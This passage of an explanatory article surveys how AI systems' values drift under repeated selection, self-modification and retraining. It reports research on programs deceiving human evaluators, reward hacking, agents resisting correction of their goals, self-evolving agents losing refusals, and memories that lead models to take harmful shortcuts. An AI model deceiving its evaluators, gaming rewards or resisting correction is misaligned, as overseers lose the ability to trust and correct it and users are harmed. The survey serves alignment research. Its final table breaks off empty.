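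The same comparison applies to a value that every descendant inherits. If programs with the value have a higher long-run growth rate than those without it, the value takes over, even if it lowers fitness at first. But equal long-run growth rates don't guarantee that the value survives. Suppose programs without it always have a fitness of 1, while those with it have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in successive generations. The difference in fitness shrinks towards zero and both long-run growth rates are 1, yet after 99 generations the number of programs with the value has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, and their share of the population from 50% to about 1%.

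### Preservation and locking

Harris then considers two conditions that limit how far fitness can fall. One, preservation, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor. In the long run, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. Harris proves this by following only the descendants in lines where fitness never drops. If the starting program has fitness f, the number of these descendants multiplies by at least ηf each generation.

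This guarantee is weak if η is small. At η = 0.1 and a maximum fitness of 2, the floor is 0.2. Average fitness may also never settle. In another of Harris's examples, a main line of programs with a fitness of 1 keeps producing side branches whose starting fitness alternates between zero and a positive number. If η and that number are both 0.5, the population's average fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625, although a program with a fitness of 1 is always present.

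Locking, a stronger condition, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

The proof compares growth rates. With a maximum fitness of 2 and η = 0.1, for example, the population can be divided into two groups, locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 and all other programs. In the second group, programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 each generation. An unlocked program may have a higher fitness, up to 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies that belong to the first group, so it adds at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 programs to the second. The second group therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 each generation.

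Since fitnesses arbitrarily close to 2 are reachable, a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95 will eventually appear. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 every generation, so they outgrow everything outside the high-fitness locked group. That group's share of the population approaches 100%, which brings the average fitness to at least 1.9. The same argument works for any threshold below 2. If the others outnumber the locked copies a million to one at the start, the locked copies catch up within about 530 generations. But the theorem gives no limit on how long such a program takes to appear.

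Locking preserves everything about a program, including its held objective, but selection still acts between locked programs. In the earlier example, if the programs that hold the value are locked at a fitness of 1.0 and the others at 1.1, the value's share of the population still falls below 1% within 50 generations. An archive outside the competition would keep the value available but wouldn't put it back into use.

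Average fitness can converge without any program keeping a lasting share of the population. In one example, a line of programs has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each program leaves locked copies. Average fitness approaches 1, but newer, slightly fitter locked copies keep replacing the older ones. If each program on the line had a different value, no value would keep a lasting share either.

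The upper limit on fitness is essential. Suppose fitness along the main line rises very fast and without limit, and 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 1% are even fitter successors and 89% have zero fitness. Nearly 89% of the population can have zero fitness in every generation while average fitness goes to infinity. Harris leaves open whether average fitness could repeatedly fall back to low levels in other cases without a limit.

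### From fitness to usefulness

Harris uses "utility" for how much good a program does for people, which may differ from its fitness. He writes μ(f) for the average utility of programs with fitness f. His theorem requires locking, bounded fitness, and a μ that is bounded and continuous over the range of reachable fitnesses. Expected utility then converges to μ(f*), the average utility at the highest reachable fitness f*.

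This can still be a bad result. If most of the robots near the top score use the bin-tipping trick, μ(f*) is low, and the population converges to that low utility. If μ has no lower bound, even a tiny share of bad programs can matter. Harris gives the example of log f, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. If such a program might appear, expected utility can be minus infinity even when almost every program is close to the maximum.

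He also models fitness as the sum of two parts, a program's capability and its deception of the people who evaluate it. A program inherits the two parts independently, and being deceptive does not affect how likely it is to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

For example, suppose capability can add up to 1.2 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.3. Only a program with the maximum of both reaches 1.5. A fully capable but honest program has a fitness of 1.2, so the ratio of such programs to those at 1.5 falls by 20% per generation. After 20 generations, it is about 1% of its initial value. This result assumes that capability and deception are independent. If every way of deceiving evaluators lost more fitness through reduced capability than it gained through approval, the fittest program would be honest.

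Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the direct reward for deceiving human evaluators. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit the task itself, known as reward hacking. GenProg's empty list, for example, passed an automated test without fooling any human judge. Automated measurement can also reward programs for behaving differently when tested, as it did with the digital organisms described earlier.

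Harris calls his conclusions provisional, and the model leaves out much of what might happen among real AI systems. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what other programs or people do. They can't combine their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. Total utility is the sum of each program's contribution. The fitness function is fixed, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover a team that keeps revising its tests as it discovers new tricks.

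### A simulation with imperfect tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies the gap between score and value in finite populations. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks in a test). A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative and its signal is positive. The test questions activate some of the beliefs, and a model's fitness is based on their average signal. Roulette-wheel selection picks the parents, and a selection-pressure setting controls how strongly it favours high scores. Children copy their parents' beliefs, and in some versions mutation swaps beliefs for random ones from a common pool.

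The correlation ρ between true value and signal determines how informative the test is. In the simplest version, the average true value of beliefs with signal a is ρ × a, so selecting for the signal improves true value only in proportion to ρ. The results fit this, with the final true value ranging from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1. Final test scores were around 0.4 at every correlation, so they gave almost no indication of whether the population had become more useful.

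When appearance and effect were unrelated (ρ = 0), an average of 35% of the final beliefs were deceptive, compared with 25% expected at the start. Selection tends to remove beliefs that look bad, and in this case half of those that look good are harmful. Without mutation, stronger selection made little difference to the final outcome and mainly made one set of beliefs take over sooner.

Another version drew the beliefs from three clusters: good beliefs with a high signal, harmful beliefs with an equally high signal, and neutral beliefs with a low one. When the clusters were equally common, the final true value was about zero because selection favoured the good and harmful clusters equally and their effects cancelled out. When the harmful cluster supplied only 10% of the pool, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of these may have come from the neutral cluster, where a belief can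 also have a slightly negative value and a positive signal, so the harmful cluster's share may not have tripled.

Mutation introduced new beliefs for selection to act on. At the highest selection pressure in that experiment, mutation raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96 without improving true value. This effect is larger and clearer than the effect of selection pressure on true value. With mutation, true value fell slightly, from −0.058 at the lowest pressure to −0.083 at the highest, but it varied by about as much across selection pressures in the three-cluster version without mutation.

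Eicher then compared several interventions with a baseline.

| Intervention | Change in test score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improving the correlation between signal and true value over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, together with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

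Improving the correlation reduced the deceptive share of beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 8.7. Using test questions that covered more of the possible beliefs had no significant effect on scores. On its own, updating the test lowered true value, perhaps because it disrupted the population before the population could adapt.

Eicher concludes that the combination improved results for score, true value and deception, but the change in score was not significant (p = 0.554). Eicher didn't test the interventions in pairs, so we can't tell whether updating the test contributed to the improvement. The simulation also raises the correlation by changing a setting, whereas real evaluators would have to find a way to measure true value more accurately.

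## Can each generation prove or test that the next one keeps its goals?

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, selection can remove a mutation that turns the cleaning robot from a dirt-seeker into a wall-follower only if the mutation lowers the robot's score. An agent that understood its own program could also predict how a changed version of itself would behave before adopting the change, and reject the change if that version would be worse at achieving the agent's current goal.

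In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to try to preserve its goals. An agent that wants clean rooms can expect cleaner rooms if its future self also wants them, so a change of goal usually looks like a loss when judged by its current goal. The argument assumes only that the system has a goal and can plan, not that it has a special instinct for self-preservation.

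### Which agents protect their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use from then on. A utility function gives every possible history a number for how good it is. The agent adds up expected utility over all future steps, weighting each step γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1.

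Suppose the robot gets 0.6 units of utility for each day's cleaning and γ is 0.9. It can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 unit a day whatever happens. It would then have no reason to clean, so it would stop. The three kinds of agent value this choice differently.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Behaviour the agent expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
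|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | No change | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | No change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | That of its changed self | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it counts the satisfaction its later self will report. The ignorant agent doesn't consider how changing its goal will affect its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that if it changes its goal, it will clean for one more day and then stop, so it keeps the goal.

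*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Their theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes a perfect planner that knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A robot whose utility is the reading on its dirt meter could keep that utility function forever and still raise the reading by holding dust against the meter.

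A realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal. If the team discovers that counting grams rewards tipping bins, a robot that values grams will resist having its goal corrected. If the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent would have a reason to stop that learning.

An evolved network may not be like any of these agents. The wall-follower has no stored description of its goal and makes no predictions about its successors, so Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect it to protect anything.

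### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so will bring more expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. It can even change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one.

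This guarantee is very strong, but it depends on the machine's starting assumptions, which may be wrong. The machine also skips any useful rewrite it can't find a proof for.

Another difficulty arises when an agent that relies on proofs tries to build a successor that does too. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, so they called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

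Suppose parent A wants to build child B. Both use the same formal system T, a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Both follow the rule "take an action only if T proves that it is safe". A's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Building B is itself an action, so A must first prove in T that it is safe. This means proving that everything B does will be safe.
2. A can't check B's actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A hasn't foreseen.
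3. A knows B's rule, so it can prove that whenever B acts, T proves that the action is safe.
4. A still has to get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe".

The last step is less trivial than it looks, because it amounts to the claim that anything T proves about safety is true, and A has to prove that claim inside T.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves this conditional, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent,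 which means that T proves P.

So A can complete the fourth step only for actions that T already proves safe, which are the ones A could have checked individually. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then it could prove this for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. Limits on memory and computing time don't remove the problem, because a version of the theorem also applies to proof searches with bounded resources.

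One workaround is to give each child a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a child that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve a child. Other constructions let the chain continue forever without the systems getting weaker, but some of them permit endless procrastination, in which each agent approves a successor to reach the goal later, but no agent ever reaches it.

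*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) takes up an older suggestion that the parent prove there will be a proof of safety when the child acts, instead of proving safety directly. The parent can therefore stop at the third step. The people who rely on the agents still have to trust T, but the agents no longer have to prove that T is trustworthy.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch several positive results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. If such an agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, and the environment responds only to its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result is easy to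 prove but not very informative, because no real agent can work out in advance what to do in every possible situation.

Demski and colleagues' more realistic result covers an agent that decides as it goes along. The agent doesn't know what its later self will do, only that it will use the same decision rule. The proof needs severe restrictions. Each self-modification may change just one response and may not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

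An undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes that last requirement. If the agent's estimate can be off by up to ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving the program alone. The error doesn't grow during the proof, but an agent with such an error may still choose to modify itself. All these results concern idealised agents, and Demski and colleagues call theirs preliminary.

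Large neural networks pose a more basic problem. Gödel machines can handle uncertainty by proving statements about probabilities, but *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out how hard it is to find a suitable model of a complex learning system and prove something about it. To prove that the robot never breaks a vase, the team would first have to define a vase in terms of camera pixels, then cover every picture the camera might take. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A proof program can rule out many of these in bulk, but large networks have far more units, and every new generation would need a new proof.

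### Tests with an error budget

Without a proof, the team has to rely on tests, and a bad successor can pass a test by luck. If each step has a 1% chance of losing the value unnoticed, the chance that it survives 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of surviving 100 steps, the risk at each step has to be about 0.05%.

Wu and colleagues propose a rule that limits the total risk, however many changes a system tries. The system first fixes a candidate and then compares it with the current version on fresh, randomly drawn test cases. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. If αₖ is the chance of wrongly adopting a useless candidate at attempt k, and δ is the total risk the designers will accept, then

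P(at least one adopted change is no improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The first inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, even if the events depend on each other. One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). For δ = 5%, the schedule allows 2.5% at the first attempt, 0.83% at the second and 0.42% at the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. If each attempt were allowed 5% instead, 100 independent attempts with useless candidates could have a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong adoption.

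They demonstrated the rule on a network that classifies photographs. Each comparison used 25,000 random draws and counted the images that only one of the two versions classified correctly. The first candidate alone was right 3,941 times, and the current version alone 954 times. Two equally good versions would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images used to choose it, but the counts on the confirmation images were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it.

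Smaller allowances require more evidence. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 236,000 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point improvement at the first attempt. At the hundredth attempt, the same chance requires about 503,000 comparisons.

Their experiments give mixed support for using the error budget. In one, a program repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical method, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When it adopted whatever looked better on eight quick tests, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, none did, and final success rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed nearly nine times as many tests. Checking each change at a constant 5% level also avoided every error, with fewer tests than the budget required. In a set of artificial problems, the budget cut the share of runs with an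 error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more useful changes, so final performance was lower.

The bound's most important limit is that it covers only the declared score. It also holds only if the score stays the same, modifications can't reach the evaluator, and the test cases are fair for a candidate that earlier results helped to choose. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) likewise limits the usual reasoning about validation to cases where designers fix the range of candidates in advance and control its capacity.

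### Allowing some losses in exchange for gains

A change that repairs one behaviour may damage another. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents built on a fixed language model. The harness is everything around the model that can change, such as its prompts, tools and code.

Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails. L is the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall average reward, and D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where it was succeeding. If D is at most δ, which here means the allowed change and not a probability, then

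overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

If the agent fails 20% of its tasks and δ is 0.05, the new harness must gain more than 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 on the failed tasks to guarantee an overall improvement.

The true values are unknown, so the rule uses estimates with error margins. It has two gates: the estimated L must be at least a threshold τ, and the estimated D must be at most δ. It also requires a positive safety margin,

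Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

where Z is now the estimated failure rate and each ε is the error margin for one estimate. With τ at 0.08 and all three error margins at 0.01, Δ is 0.08 − 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.06, or about 0.021. The chance of adopting a candidate whose true gain is below that margin is at most the chance that the error bounds fail. If this is 0.1% at each of 50 steps, then with at least 95% probability the total gain is no smaller than the sum of the margins for all the adopted changes.

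Cai and colleagues assume that the reward and the mix of user tasks stay fixed, and that the system collects fresh reference data after each adoption. Their rule can't approve further improvements once the agent is so good that any remaining gain is smaller than the losses the rule allows for.

The second gate protects old behaviour only on average. Suppose cats appear in 2% of the tasks the agent was succeeding at, and a new harness makes it fail completely at all of them. That adds only 0.02 to D, so the candidate can pass the 0.05 limit if little else changes. To protect the agent's behaviour near cats, the designers would have to measure those tasks separately.

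*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) accepts a weaker guarantee in order to adopt more useful changes. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of adopted changes that make the agent worse by more than a chosen tolerance, rather than preventing all of them. It also corrects for the reuse of test cases, under an assumption about how much reuse can bias the results. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 45.59% of adopted changes made the agent worse when the system adopted any change with a higher validation score, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

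### The number of tests for a rare failure

A rare disaster barely changes an average score, so the team may want to estimate an upper limit on its frequency directly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 tests, so the team needs about that many tests without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 47,000, and the team has to decide to allow it before seeing the results.

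These tests cover one generation. Repeating them for 100 generations takes 3 million tests, and each generation's bound still has a 5% chance of error. To be 95% confident in all 100 bounds, the team can use a 99.95% confidence level for each, which takes about 76,000 clean tests per generation, or 7.6 million in all.

These tests, like the 300-room test described earlier, cover only the kinds of situations that were sampled. Even in those situations, a low overall failure rate can hide a high risk in rare cases. If one room in 1,000 has a cat, 30,000 random rooms will include about 30 cats. A robot that hits one cat in 20 has about a 21% chance of getting through all those rooms without an accident. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so the team's bound is correct, but a household with a cat faces a much higher risk.

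### Comparison with the parent or the founder

Suppose the first robot stops 50 centimetres from a cat, and the team lets each successor stop up to 1 centimetre closer than its parent. Fifty successors in a row could pass, and the fiftieth could touch the cat. If the team compares every successor with the first robot and allows the same 1 centimetre, no robot that stops closer than 49 centimetres will pass, however many generations there are.

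Comparing each generation with its parent, with a tolerance of ε, allows a total change of up to tε after t generations. The actual change may be smaller. If each generation randomly goes 1 centimetre closer to cats or stays 1 centimetre further away, the typical change after 100 generations is about 10 centimetres. But if robots that go closer to cats also collect slightly more dirt, selection will push most of the changes in the same direction.

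In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in medical prediction software and called it bio-creep. Each version can be acceptably close to the last approved one while quality declines over many approvals. TRUST also measures its tolerance against the current version. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 successive losses of 0.9 points would each be acceptable but add up to 18 points. Gao and colleagues found much smaller declines in their experiments, with an average maximum drop of 0.047 points.

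Cai and colleagues do bound the change from the founder, but only by adding up the changes at every step. In the example above, with the failure rate still at 20% and an initial average reward of 0.75, the bound is 0.25 plus about 0.23 for each adopted change. After four changes it exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything, since rewards run from 0 to 1.

A rule that requires each version to score strictly higher than its parent avoids this problem for the score. If every version truly does score higher than its parent, every version also scores higher than the founder. But a behaviour that the score doesn't measure can still change a little each time.

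Comparing each generation with the founder also gives the team more chances to notice a harmful change. Suppose a test misses such a change 20% of the time. If the team compares each generation only with its parent, a change that passes once becomes part of the standard for the next generation. If the team compares each generation with the founder, using fresh tests, the chance of missing the same change five times in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. This assumes that the tests miss changes independently of each other.

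An agent that judges changes by its current utility function compares its successor with itself. With perfect reasoning, this preserves the original goal. But if an error slightly alters the goal, the agent that inherits the altered goal uses it to judge its own successor. To prevent this, each agent would need a record of the founder's goal or behaviour that it treats as more authoritative than its own.

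The founder is a useful standard only where its behaviour was right. A successor that learns to recognise glass ornaments will avoid ones the founder would have knocked over, and a simple comparison would count this improvement as drift. The team therefore has to decide which of the founder's responses to protect, and it can't use the founder as a reference for situations the founder couldn't recognise.

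## What happens to values when models and agents are modified again and again?

When people or agents repeatedly modify a language model, or the memory and code around it, its values often weaken within a few rounds, though nobody set out to remove them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover both models that researchers keep retraining and self-evolving agents, which change themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-evolving agent as one that changes itself in response to feedback, keeps those changes from one session to the next, and needs no human approval for each step.

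Three causes can produce the same results. Suppose the cleaning robot slows down near cats in 90% of tests, but in only 60% 20 generations later. Selection may have favoured robots that don't slow down, because they collect more dirt. Or slowing down may not have reduced the dirt collected, but learning to recognise new kinds of dirt altered weights that the robot also used to recognise cats. This side effect is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The drop may also be noise, either because random changes happened to weaken the behaviour in this run or because there were too few tests to measure it accurately.

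### A judge that picks the training answers

In a five-week project in 2026, one researcher deliberately gave language models a value and then measured how selection affected it. The models were Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which have about 4 and 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) made some favour risky gambles and others favour insecure code.

In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts. For the gamblers, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For the insecure coders, the original model scored from 0 to 1 how insecure their answers were to three questions about their own coding habits.

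Two quantities, both measured before training, predicted most of the change. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. Their product predicts how far the kept answers differ from the average answer:

average value of kept answers ≈ average value of all answers + spread × agreement

If half the answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the kept answers should choose the gamble about 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), and training moves the model towards 70%. If all six answers choose the gamble, the spread is zero, and the judge can't change the value whichever answers it picks. This formula is another form of the selection term in the Price equation. It leaves out a factor for how strict the selection is, because that factor is close to 1 when two answers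 out of six are kept.

The researcher compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed the value wouldn't change. The errors below are average distances on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| The next round, from the answers the judge kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| The end of the run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The forecast was only moderately better than the baseline for a single round but much better for a whole run, although the whole-run baseline was easy to beat because many runs moved a long way. Most of the movement came in the first rounds, so the forecast was almost as good four rounds ahead (an error of 0.130) as one round ahead (0.100).

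The researcher also built a simulation with three sources of noise: the small number of answers used to measure the value, the judge's choices, and the training. The simulated runs ended with a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 for the real ones. Noise could change a run's direction. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the value rose in some and fell in others, because each model's new answers changed how well the judge's preferences matched the value.

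Two interventions, each tried only once, support the idea that selection was driving the change. One model's answers had become so similar that its value had stopped changing, but it began to change again when the researcher added answers from the original model. Another model had become almost entirely risk-seeking, and that shift reversed when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer.

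This experiment gives the clearest evidence of selection acting on a value, but the value was unusually easy to track. The researcher had only just installed it and knew how to score it. Values that developers care about, such as honesty, are harder to score and may be more deeply established in the model.

### Training on self-made tasks

A value can also weaken when no judge is choosing between answers that express it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to a self-evolving agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

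For the model route, they tested language models from Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then learns by solving them. Every model gave fewer safe responses after this training. They also repeated the training on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, checking safety every 10 steps, and found that it fell gradually. The training data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

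Forgetting is the most natural explanation. Training on coding tasks changes weights that may also affect how a model responds to harmful requests, even though it doesn't reward the model for helping with them. Some of these models were base versions, which had less to forget because they had not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. However, Shao and colleagues saw a similar decline in a 70-billion-weight model that had received such training, after it learned from planning tasks made by another method.

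The clearest loss was in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and practises on tasks suited to its current ability. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. For one Absolute Zero model, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

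### Evolution strategies and side effects

Evolution strategies, which move a network's weights towards the random changes that scored well, now also work on large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 randomly altered copies at each step. The paper compared them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that has a model answer the same question several times and makes the better answers more likely.

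One of their experiments tested whether the models would exploit a flawed reward. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers and rewarded it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, not for being correct. Some GRPO runs produced short strings of meaningless symbols. GRPO normally prevents this by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original, but in these runs the penalty was absent or weak. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense even without such a penalty.

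Qiu and colleagues think the reason is that evolution strategies optimize the average reward of many noisy copies of a model, and a trick that works only with very precise weights will fail in most of them. This resembles survival of the flattest. Averaging would not stop a trick that still works when the weights change slightly, such as the cleaning robot's wall-following.

The evidence is also limited to four runs of 1,000 steps for each of two settings of evolution strategies. Even if the method exploited the reward in a quarter of all runs, a set of eight runs would show no exploitation about 10% of the time.

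Qiu and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which shows how differently two models assign probabilities to the same text. At almost the same reward, the model trained with evolution strategies had a divergence of 0.27 from the original, compared with 1.38 for GRPO. They take a low divergence as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested those abilities more directly and came to a different conclusion. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given result. During training, they tested it on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose a sensible continuation of a short text.

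With evolution strategies, the Countdown score stopped improving much after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them.

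The update rule suggests why the damage continued after the puzzle score levelled off. Qiu and colleagues rescale the 30 scores at every step so that their standard deviation is 1. When all the copies do almost equally well, this magnifies the small differences that remain, so the steps stay about as large as before. For a weight that has no influence on the score, the typical random step is

α/√N

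where α is the learning rate and N is the number of copies. With α = 0.0005, which Qiu and colleagues used in one of their settings, and N = 30, each step is about 0.00009. Random steps partly cancel, but after 1,000 of them the weight has typically moved by about 0.003. If billions of weights move like this, they may well damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. In that case, noise causes the forgetting, and testing more copies at each step would reduce it.

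The two teams also disagree about performance. On Countdown, with the same 1.5-billion-weight model, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less. They suggest that different GRPO software, settings or test procedures may explain the disagreement.

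Their results on forgetting don't directly contradict each other, because Qiu and colleagues used a larger model and measured divergence on prompts like those in the training task. A model can stay close to the original on such prompts and still get worse at something else. HellaSwag is only one test, and it measures an ability, so neither experiment shows how evolution strategies affect a value such as refusing harmful requests.

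### Memories that change behaviour

An agent can change a great deal while its model's weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, which summarises its past attempts at programming tasks and adds the lessons to later prompts. They built it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it work through a set of software problems for three rounds, and then asked it to write harmful programs.

| | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
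|---|---|---|
| Before, with no memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| After three rounds, with a warning about the memories | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Warning the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently restored 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which its refusal rate had fallen. After three rounds, a quarter of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

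The lessons came from ordinary programming, where refusing rarely helps, so they might teach the agent always to produce a solution. But a long prompt of programming advice might also distract the model from the harm in a request, whatever the advice was. Testing the agent with equally long but irrelevant text instead would help separate these explanations.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They made 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring patients told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested took any.

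That control shows that the memories caused the behaviour, but not how often agents would collect such memories on their own. Shao and colleagues looked at this in a simulated 100-round customer service job, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds too freely. The agent's memory had turned a single lucky event into a lasting policy, so noise and selection by ratings both contributed.

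Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a similar effect in agents that could solve mathematics problems with or without a programming tool. An agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. To make up for the extra 0.5-point deduction, the tool had to raise the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem (0.5/1.2), but only 10 percentage points on a hard one (0.5/5).

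The agents first worked on a few easy problems, and a record of their decisions and rewards went into the next prompt. Han and colleagues then tested them on hard problems. They compared an ordinary 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with two versions they had trained to use the tool. They trained one with GRPO and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

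| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
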